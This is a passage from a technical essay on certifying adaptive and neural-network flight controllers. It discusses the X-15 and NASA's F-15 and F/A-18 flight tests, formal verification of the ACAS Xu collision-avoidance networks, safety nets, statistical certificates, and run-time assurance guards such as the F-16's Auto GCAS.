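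A low gain is also dangerous, because the controller may have little time to adapt once the aircraft starts to diverge. Newer designs, such as L1 adaptive control, separate the speed of adaptation from the stability of the aircraft and come with mathematical guarantees for both. Those guarantees depend on assumptions about the aircraft that might not hold once it is damaged.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

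The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. A tail deflection that turns an aircraft sharply in thick air does almost nothing at 250,000 feet, so a controller with fixed settings could not suit the whole flight. The third X-15 therefore carried the MH-96, a self-adjusting controller made by Honeywell. It raised its gains until it detected the small oscillation that appears when a gain is too high, then reduced them. This method is different from the update law above.

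*The X-15 3-65 Accident* examines the loss of this aircraft on 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight. An electrical disturbance had degraded the controls during the climb. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, let the nose drift away from the direction of flight, possibly because he misread a display, and the aircraft entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of a spin at about 120,000 feet, still high enough for a recovery, but then began to pitch violently up and down. With the tail surfaces already moving as fast as their actuators allowed, the MH-96 did not reduce its gain, although the thickening air gave each movement more effect. The accelerations incapacitated Adams, and the aircraft broke up with him aboard.

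The MH-96 probably prevented the recovery, though it didn't start the accident. Any safeguard that relied on the pilot to switch off the adaptation was useless once he was incapacitated. The 64 earlier flights had given little warning. Even if the failure rate were constant, 64 flights without a loss would support only a claim that the loss rate was below about one in 21. The failure also arose in a combination of spin, descent and saturated controls that those flights had not included.

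Judging all adaptive control by the MH-96 would be unfair. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the controllers NASA flew in that period as experimental or prototype equipment that nobody had seriously tried to optimise. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the accident in simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and used modern theory to design a replacement that they call provably correct. Their theory addresses the weakness the accident exposed, but the proof applies to a mathematical model of the X-15 rather than the aircraft itself, and they already knew which flight the new controller had to survive when they designed it.

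### The F-15: a better response in pitch and a new problem in roll

In 2006 NASA flew a neural-network controller on a heavily modified F-15 fighter as part of its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The network had only 23 weights. For each of three axes (pitch, roll and yaw), it multiplied a few signals by weights and added up the results. An update law adjusted the weights eighty times a second to reduce the tracking error. Engineers limited the size of each weight and gave the learning a dead zone, so that small errors would not change the weights. They set the dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors that occurred during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

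*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests in which software froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Moving the stick forward or back then produced half the intended pitching force and more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst, and anything above 3 calls for improvement. With no failure, they gave ratings of 2 and 3. The next table shows their ratings for holding an exact position with the stabilator frozen at three angles.

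| Stabilator angle, relative to its normal setting | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A found the damaged aircraft alarming at first, but by a later flight he had learned to handle it without any help from the software. He was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, and his second rating was two points better than his first. An adaptive controller therefore has to be compared with a pilot who is also adapting, although a pilot in a real emergency would not get a second flight.

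The network made the aircraft respond more quickly in pitch, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. Pilot A said the aircraft felt more like the undamaged one. But Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and enlarge it.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis. It reduced unwanted pitching, as intended, but distorted the response in roll. They put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and showed that increasing a different weight would have corrected the distortion. The update law had barely changed that weight because formation flying mainly requires corrections in pitch. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond,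 but might have made it too sensitive.

In a separate test, the engineers made the F-15 less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the airflow. This imitated accidents such as one in 1984, when an aircraft crashed after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how close the aircraft came to instability without adaptation. At the mildest setting, the control loop could lose about 46 per cent of its gain, or tolerate an extra delay of about 0.24 seconds, before becoming unstable. At the most severe setting, the limits were 7 per cent and 0.12 seconds.

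Adaptation increased these margins at the settings NASA tried, which did not include the most severe. However, the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so a margin measured at one moment might not apply a minute later. The network also had no measurement of the margin. It reduced tracking error, which often makes an aircraft more stable, and stopped once the error was small enough. An aircraft could therefore follow the pilot's commands well while remaining close to instability.

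### The F/A-18: simpler laws and a wingtip vortex

NASA's next tests, on the F/A-18 in 2011, used simpler update laws that it hoped would be easier to verify. The simplest was essentially the roll law described earlier, with a similar one for pitch. A damped version added terms to prevent over-adaptation. The most complex version also estimated outside disturbances. The pilot switched the adaptation on with a button, as a pilot might in an emergency.

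All three control laws reduced the tracking error when the simulated damage removed damping in pitch or roll. They improved the pilots' ratings for moving into position behind another aircraft, but helped less with holding an exact position. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, also tested a fault that made sideways movements of the stick pitch the aircraft. With that fault, the most complex law raised the handling from the middle of three official levels to the best. The designers had required that adaptation do no harm when nothing was wrong, but on an undamaged aircraft the same law made the response to the stick less predictable, and one pilot rated it 5 for moving into position.

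A small tracking error did not always mean good handling. With reduced pitch damping, the damped law brought one pilot's tracking error back to about the healthy aircraft's level, but he rated the handling 5 instead of 2. Both pilots found all three laws hard to predict with this fault.

Another aircraft's wake caused the worst event. During formation flight with reduced roll damping, the damped law had reached the correct value of θ when the F/A-18 flew too close to the wake from the other aircraft's wingtip, which pushed it steadily to one side. The update law multiplies the tracking error by the roll rate, whatever caused the error. The steady push therefore drove θ to zero, which brought back the simulated damage, and then to the opposite of its correct value, which doubled the damage. The pilot experienced a severe oscillation. Hanson and colleagues proposed a filter that removes steady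 signals before they reach the roll law. A similar filter had already worked in pitch.

That repair is sensible, but it came after the engineers had seen the problem. The flights also provide only limited evidence about unforeseen damage. Software simulated the faults by altering commands or the controller's aerodynamic data. In the F/A-18 tests, the pilots flew at one speed and altitude and could not practise landing. The update laws had no advance information about which fault would occur, but the engineers had tuned them in a simulator against a wide range of failures. On the F-15, they had also added connections between pitch and roll to the network so that it could compensate for lopsided damage. The engineers were therefore already familiar with these faults when they decided what the weights could change.

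### Reinforcement learning and faults absent from training

More recently, researchers have replaced the handwritten update law with reinforcement learning. A program flies a simulated aircraft many thousands of times, receives a score for how well it follows commands, and adjusts a neural network to raise the score. The network may then stay fixed in flight, so that its tolerance of damage comes from its training, or it may keep learning, which brings back the problem of stability.

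In 2022, Killian Dally and Erik-Jan van Kampen of Delft University of Technology reported on a flight controller that was frozen after training. They trained it on a simulated, undamaged Cessna Citation, a small business jet. They then jammed the rudder, removed 70 per cent of the ailerons' effectiveness, added ice and moved the centre of gravity, and the controller still completed a climbing turn. It had not trained on these faults, so in that respect the test was stricter than NASA's. But the researchers chose the faults themselves, all of them standard, and tested the controller only in simulation.

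Other projects include random faults in the training and test the network on new faults of the same types. Success shows that the network can handle a rudder jammed at 12 degrees after training with 10 and 15, but it is little evidence that the network can handle a type of fault it hasn't trained on. Flight tests help show whether a controller trained in simulation works on a real aircraft at all. In 2024 Delft and the German Aerospace Center reported flying a real Citation with reinforcement-learning controllers that adapt in flight. But no test team will remove part of a wing with a crew aboard, so evidence about severe damage has to come mostly from simulators and small unmanned aircraft.

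### What DO-178 asks of a controller that keeps changing

In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study sponsored by the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined whether software like this could be certified. Their test case was a flight controller that continuously calculates new settings but applies them only when the pilot or a fault monitor triggers it. They compared it with each DO-178 objective. No commercial aircraft used such a controller at the time.

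| What DO-178 requires | Difficulty for a controller that learns in flight |
|---|---|
| Requirements that capture all of the software's behaviour | The behaviour depends on what the aircraft has experienced |
| Traceability between requirements and code | It is hard to show that no unintended behaviour exists |
| Tests with normal and abnormal inputs | The learned settings have infinitely many possible values, and each could change the result |
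| A correct expected result for every test | The result depends on learned settings that the testers cannot observe |
| Tests that exercise the whole structure of the code | Running every line does not cover the learned settings |
| Known limits on computing time and memory | The worst case is harder to find when the settings change |

Wilkinson and colleagues call these objectives difficult to satisfy but do not call them impossible, and they did not finish the analysis. Some objectives, such as following coding standards, were probably no harder than usual. The controller always produces the same output given the same inputs and learned settings, so randomness is not the obstacle, but testing alone cannot cover all the settings it might learn.

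Wilkinson and colleagues recommended that developers first build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe, and derive requirements from it. The requirements would specify when adaptation may start, what range each learned setting may have, and what happens if a setting leaves that range. Developers would then rely more on mathematical proof and simulation than on testing. Wilkinson and colleagues believed that this approach could fit within existing regulations. However, it requires sorting the learned settings into a manageable number of groups and measuring how many of them the verification has covered, and they knew of no way to do either.

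NASA's flights show that these protections can also prevent useful adaptation. The study recommends a dead band so that a controller does not learn from noise, but on the F-15 a dead band blocked the change that would have stopped the oscillation. The study also recommends limits on learned settings, but one of the F-15's pitch weights reached its limit, and a higher limit might have restored more of the normal response.

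Freezing the settings before flight would avoid most of these difficulties, and EASA's proposed rules would bar online learning altogether. The disadvantage would be greatest after severe damage, when Wilkinson and colleagues thought that direct adaptation, which changes the controller's settings without first identifying the fault, might be the only way to keep an aircraft stable. They warned that it may also be infeasible to set safe limits or provide a backup in that situation, because the ordinary controller may no longer be able to fly the damaged aircraft. The case for trusting the adaptive controller would then rest entirely on analysis done before the flight with a model of imagined damage.

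## ACAS Xu: what can be proved about a neural network that gives steering advice

Engineers can analyse a network much more thoroughly before flight if it has stopped learning. The best-known example in aviation is a set of small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Researchers have proved that some statements about these networks hold for every input in a range. They have also found encounters in which the networks steer the aircraft into a collision.

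### From a probability model to a table to 45 networks

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X is a family of systems intended to succeed it. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives advice to turn left or right.

The designers of ACAS X described encounters as a Markov decision process rather than writing rules such as "turn right if the intruder is within two miles". In this kind of model, each action leads to various next situations with stated probabilities. The designers set a penalty for each outcome, high for a near collision and low for an unnecessary alert. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation by working backwards from the end of the encounter, a method called dynamic programming.

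Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a turn command a penalty of 10. If flying straight leads to a near collision once in 500 times, its expected penalty is 20. If turning lowers the chance to once in 5,000, its expected penalty is 10 + 2 = 12, so the computer enters "turn" in the table. If flying straight led to a near collision only once in 2,000 times, its expected penalty would be 5 and the entry would be "carry on". The computer then moves one step earlier and uses these expected penalties as the penalties for what might happen next.

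The finished table is too big for the computers on aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of 1,000.

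The early prototype that researchers have studied most consists of 45 networks. Each takes five numbers as input: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height determine which network is used. That network scores five options: carrying on (officially "clear of conflict"), or turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

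Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,300 weights and offsets. All 45 networks together have roughly 600,000 of these numbers, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended badly, the tests would only bound the failure rate at about two per million encounters. The networks also accept any distance or angle, including values between the table's entries, so a finite number of tests always leaves some inputs untested.

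### How Reluplex searches for a violation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to close those gaps. The method relies on the networks' simple arithmetic. Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either on, when it outputs the sum unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the whole network is a set of linear equations.

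Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a violation. It looks for values that satisfy the network's equations and combine an input in the permitted range with an output that violates the property. If no such values exist, the property holds for every input in the range. Any values that do exist are a counterexample, which engineers can check by running the network.

A made-up network with two units shows the procedure. Its only input is the distance d to the other aircraft in miles:

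h₁ = max(0, d − 1)

h₂ = max(0, d − 3)

y = 2 − h₁ + 2h₂

The aircraft turns if y is greater than 1. The property to prove is that it does not turn when the distance d to the other aircraft is between 2 and 4 miles. A violation requires 2 ≤ d ≤ 4 and y > 1.

Two units that can each be on or off give up to four cases. But d − 1 is at least 1 throughout this range, so the first unit is always on and h₁ = d − 1. The second unit could be in either state, so the verifier has to split the problem and try both:

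- If it is off, d is at most 3 and y = 3 − d. For y to exceed 1, d would have to be below 2, which is outside the range.
- If it is on, d is at least 3 and y = 3 − d + 2(d − 3) = d − 3. For y to exceed 1, d would have to be above 4, which is also outside the range.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for all the infinitely many distances between 2 and 4 miles. If the range extended to 5 miles, the second case would allow a violation. At 4.5 miles, y is 1.5, and the aircraft would turn to avoid a distant intruder after ignoring a closer one. The original proof is still valid, but it covers only distances up to 4 miles.

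A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output, treating them as separate variables, and uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, to find values that satisfy everything else. It then repairs any mismatches between inputs and outputs one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Meanwhile it keeps narrowing the range of each unit's possible values, which often fixes a unit as on or off, as happened with h₁. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

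No such shortcut is likely to work on every network. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also solve a large class of notoriously hard puzzles. One of these puzzles is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the task is to find a choice of true and false that satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

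1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C)).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A network can therefore encode the whole puzzle, and finding an input that produces a certain output means solving the puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such puzzle quickly.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

Earlier tools for this task had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. The times in the table are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex reached a result.

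| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "carry on" stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 networks, no result on 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "carry on" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 |
| 3. With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "carry on" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. With a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away, the advice is never "carry on" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 |
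| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. With an intruder far enough away, the advice is "carry on" | Proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No result on 1 | – |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "carry on" or "weak left" | Refuted on 1 | 11 |
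| 9. With an intruder nearby and "weak right" as the previous advice, the advice changes to "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10. With a distant intruder, the advice is "carry on" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 |

The second property failed because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The researchers later judged this acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The failure of property 8 was a real error, because the network did not match the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

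Reluplex checked properties that are much narrower than their descriptions in words. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft. At those speeds, aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the unmanned aircraft just over 20 feet sideways in that time, so the advice would come too late to help. Property 6 covers a wide range of distances and speeds, but only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite.

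Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the inputs could change the advice. They chose five inputs and five sizes of neighbourhood around each. For three of the inputs, they proved that the advice stayed the same even in the largest neighbourhood. For the other two, they found a nearby input with different advice. For one of the first three, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest neighbourhood and four hours for one ten times as wide.

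Reluplex's proofs could be wrong because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result. For software whose failure would be catastrophic, a regulator would probably want an independent check of each proof.

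### How correct advice can still end in a collision

All ten properties concern a single run of one network. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, based on the aircraft's new position. A network proved to always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead could still alternate between strong left and strong right every second, and the aircraft would fly almost straight. To rule out a collision, a proof has to cover the closed loop, meaning the networks and the motion of the aircraft together.

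Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. If the system was unsafe under these assumptions, it was very unlikely to be safe in real conditions.

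They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that a finite number of network runs could cover every case. Then they worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the states in which the aircraft were at the same height and within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to that group. They repeated this step until no earlier positions remained, which ruled out the collision, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

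The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Because rounding could have caused the collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and exact inputs, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the unmanned aircraft is already moving clear of a fast intruder approaching from behind, but the system turns it back into the intruder's path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

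Bak and Tran proved the system safe when they limited the unmanned aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. The limit on speed also makes it much less useful, because the official standards for ACAS Xu cover speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second), and nearly all of the proven range is above that.

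*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives another closed-loop proof, for a simplified system called HorizontalCAS. It shows that the system's networks would keep the two aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart if the aircraft using the system flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when the speeds were equal. The analysis allows the intruder to manoeuvre in any way it can, and an intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the other aircraft can chase it until they collide. A proof of safety in that situation would need an assumption about how the intruder behaves.

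It is less clear what Bak and Tran's collisions mean for the safety of ACAS Xu. They studied an early prototype, and the original table might fail in some of the same encounters. They also ran ordinary simulations with random starting conditions, in which about one in 88,000 encounters between aircraft at the same height ended in a collision. This is not the rate in real traffic, because they drew the speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range.

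Developers usually judge such a system by comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. By that measure, a system that prevents a hundred and causes one is a clear success. The tail chase is part of h, the disasters that a system causes on flights that would otherwise have been uneventful. Closed-loop search can't measure h, because it doesn't show how often an encounter occurs, but it can find failures that testing would miss. In 150 million random same-height simulations, the fastest unmanned aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a same-height collision at 882 feet per second.

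### Safety nets: storing the network's mistakes

Since the table already contains the intended advice, engineers can also compare the network with it entry by entry. They can then store the correct advice for every entry the network gets wrong in a small extra table, called a safety net. In flight, the computer looks in the extra table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination matches the original table at every entry, though a worse network needs a larger extra table.

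Developers normally keep some examples out of training to check that a network has learned a general pattern and not just memorised the answers. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, trained and tested on the complete table because they wanted the network to memorise it. They used HorizontalCAS and its counterpart VerticalCAS, which gives advice to climb or descend.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
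|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the extra tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The best networks had three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 units each. On a workstation, both systems produced advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and ACAS X needs it only once a second. The systems' total sizes were about 5 and 223 MiB, while Christensen and colleagues say a purely table-based ACAS X would need 4 GiB or more.

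That comparison is too favourable, because the simplified systems have much smaller tables than the real one. HorizontalCAS has about 2.15 million entries. A plain list of the correct advice, with one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VerticalCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the safety net to about 20 MiB, but the list could be stored more compactly too. They also estimate that a full-sized table for ACAS Xu would have about a billion entries per network. The method may save memory on a table of that size, but they did not test it on one.

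Their guarantee of correct advice also applies only at the table's entries. The computer rounds the real situation to the nearest entry, and the bearings in HorizontalCAS are 9 degrees apart. An intruder 20,000 feet away can therefore be about 1,600 feet to one side of the position the computer uses. The original table-based systems reduced this problem by interpolating between entries. A safety net from 2021, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, used formal verification to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each of 304,000 boxes of inputs, and stored the boxes where agreement could not be proved. It covered the gaps between entries, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft at the same height.

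In either version, "correct" means matching the table. If the table contains a bad manoeuvre, the safety net will reproduce it. The table accounts only for the kinds of encounter its designers included in their probability model, and the safety net can't make up for any they left out.

### Larger networks and statistical certificates

Few networks are as small as these. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes formal proof as impractical for networks of more than a few thousand units. This limit is rough because the difficulty also depends on the property being proved. On the same network, one proof took 6 seconds and another took four hours. Proofs that cover only inputs close to a given one can be feasible for larger networks than proofs that cover a whole operational design domain.

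Networks that process camera images are the hardest to verify. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) concluded that formal verifiers were too slow and too restricted for real aerospace models, which often have millions of parameters. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify, because an image contains many thousands of numbers and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a runway. Cofer (2023), of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, expected in his slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that simple networks would be able to qualify even for the most critical functions, but thought that complex ones could not yet qualify.

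Statistical certification replaces proof with an estimate of how often the network fails. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on a network of any size. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and that developers use a tool called RoMA to show that their networks meet it. RoMA makes many small random changes to one input and, for each change, records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA calculates how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs.

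Levy and Perl report that, on the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the values from an exact count of failures and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. They consider this accurate enough for safety-critical uses, but that is doubtful for the most critical functions in aviation. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples will contain no scores close to that. The result would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the scores still follow a normal distribution that far out, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not hold everywhere.

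Averaging over inputs has a similar limit. gRoMA relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of inputs needed to estimate an average within a margin t. For 95 per cent confidence, that number is about 1.84/t², which is about 18,000 for a margin of one percentage point and nearly two billion billion for a margin of one in a billion.

Statistical methods are more useful when the network's failure would do less harm. Durand and colleagues designed their method for a camera system that finds the runway. The method uses the results of early simulations to choose later ones, so it needs fewer runs to estimate the failure rate. Conventional software monitors and limits the network's output, and their illustrative safety analysis allows the network to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 approaches without a failure would support a claim that the network meets that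 limit, if they were representative of the approaches in service.

### When there is no table to compare with

ACAS Xu was well suited to proof because each network had only five inputs and a table already contained the intended answer. Cofer considers machine learning unnecessary for this kind of task, since other methods exist and the networks only save memory or computing time. In an unforeseen situation, by contrast, nobody has calculated the right answer, and the inputs may leave out what matters most. For example, ACAS Xu has no input for a damaged rudder, so a proof that it commands a strong right turn would still hold if the aircraft could no longer turn right.

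Engineers can prove that a network will never do certain things without knowing what it ought to do instead. Cofer and his colleagues checked a Boeing collision-avoidance network that was not based on a lookup table. They confirmed that it always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Properties like these could limit an AI that had to improvise in an emergency, but only if the forbidden action is wrong in every emergency. Aviation law lets a captain break even its own rules in an emergency, because an action they forbid may sometimes be the right one.

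## The X-62A and Auto GCAS: an unproven controller behind a verified guard

Flying into a hillside at speed is wrong in almost any emergency, so it is a good candidate for a forbidden action. Engineers can add a simpler system that takes control from the AI while the aircraft can still recover. They can then prove that this system works instead of proving that the AI will never attempt the forbidden action. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

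### The Simplex architecture and its switching rule

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. An unverified primary controller flies the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and if so, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup. The primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the proof doesn't depend on what it commands. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as a similar example. A complex controller normally flies it, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the simpler design.

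Control has to switch to the backup well before the aircraft reaches the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The paper therefore defines a safe state as one from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Control must switch while the vehicle is still in a safe state.

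For an aircraft descending towards flat ground, the backup needs a height of

vτ + v²/(2a),

where v is the rate of descent, τ is the delay before the pull-up takes effect, and a is the net upward acceleration. The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost while the pull-up stops the descent. With a descent of 100 m/s, a delay of one second and an acceleration of 39 m/s², these are 100 and 128 metres, so the guard must act above about 230 metres. That acceleration corresponds to a pull-up at 5 g, since 1 g only supports the aircraft's weight. A real guard needs a little more height because it checks at intervals. At ten checks a second, the aircraft falls 10 metres between one check and the next.

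At each check, the monitor can simulate the primary controller's next command followed by the backup's entire recovery. If the simulated path stays clear of the ground and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over. An aeroplane can't end its recovery by stopping, as a car can, so designers often have it circle at a safe height.

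Some newer guards adjust the primary controller's commands gradually instead of switching abruptly. They use a control barrier function, a measure of the remaining safety margin. If m is the margin, the guard enforces

dm/dt ≥ −km.

With k at 0.5 per second, an aircraft's margin may shrink by at most 100 metres per second when it is 200 metres, but by only 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres. The margin shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the guard chooses the one closest to the primary controller's.

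The main attraction of a verified guard for AI is that the guard's proof stays valid when developers change the primary controller. Retraining a network would normally restart the count of failure-free hours. A guard can also reduce the number of hours needed. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the AI needed about 10 million failure-free hours to show that it would cause fewer disasters than it prevented. If a guard stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the AI could make such errors 100 times as often, and 100,000 hours without one would be enough. But somebody would first have to establish the figure of 99 in 100, counting every kind of dangerous error the AI makes, including those that no monitor checks for.

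In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for this kind of architecture in unmanned aircraft, and it revised the standard in 2021. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call the two versions the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. They consider run-time assurance the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers in the near term. The standard allows for several backups, each for a different danger, and these can conflict. One design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

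### Auto GCAS: a guard for human pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the system has no learned component. It continually predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear.

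In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By late 2023, according to Hobbs and Li, the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it, so the saves are good evidence that a guard can work against a danger its designers understood well.

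The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it cannot prevent collisions when it is off. In one study, a pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

To find out when pilots would feel an activation was unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. In the example above, the aircraft falls 150 metres in that time. The guard therefore has to act above 230 metres to save the aircraft, but below 380 metres to avoid annoying the pilot. Pilots can select a mode with smaller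 safety margins for low flying.

Other rules prevent the system from activating during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. It also must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Without that rule, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Switching off the guard is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying, but the same rule would leave an unproven AI controller unguarded after some kinds of damage.

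### The X-62A: learned agents with a pilot as the backup

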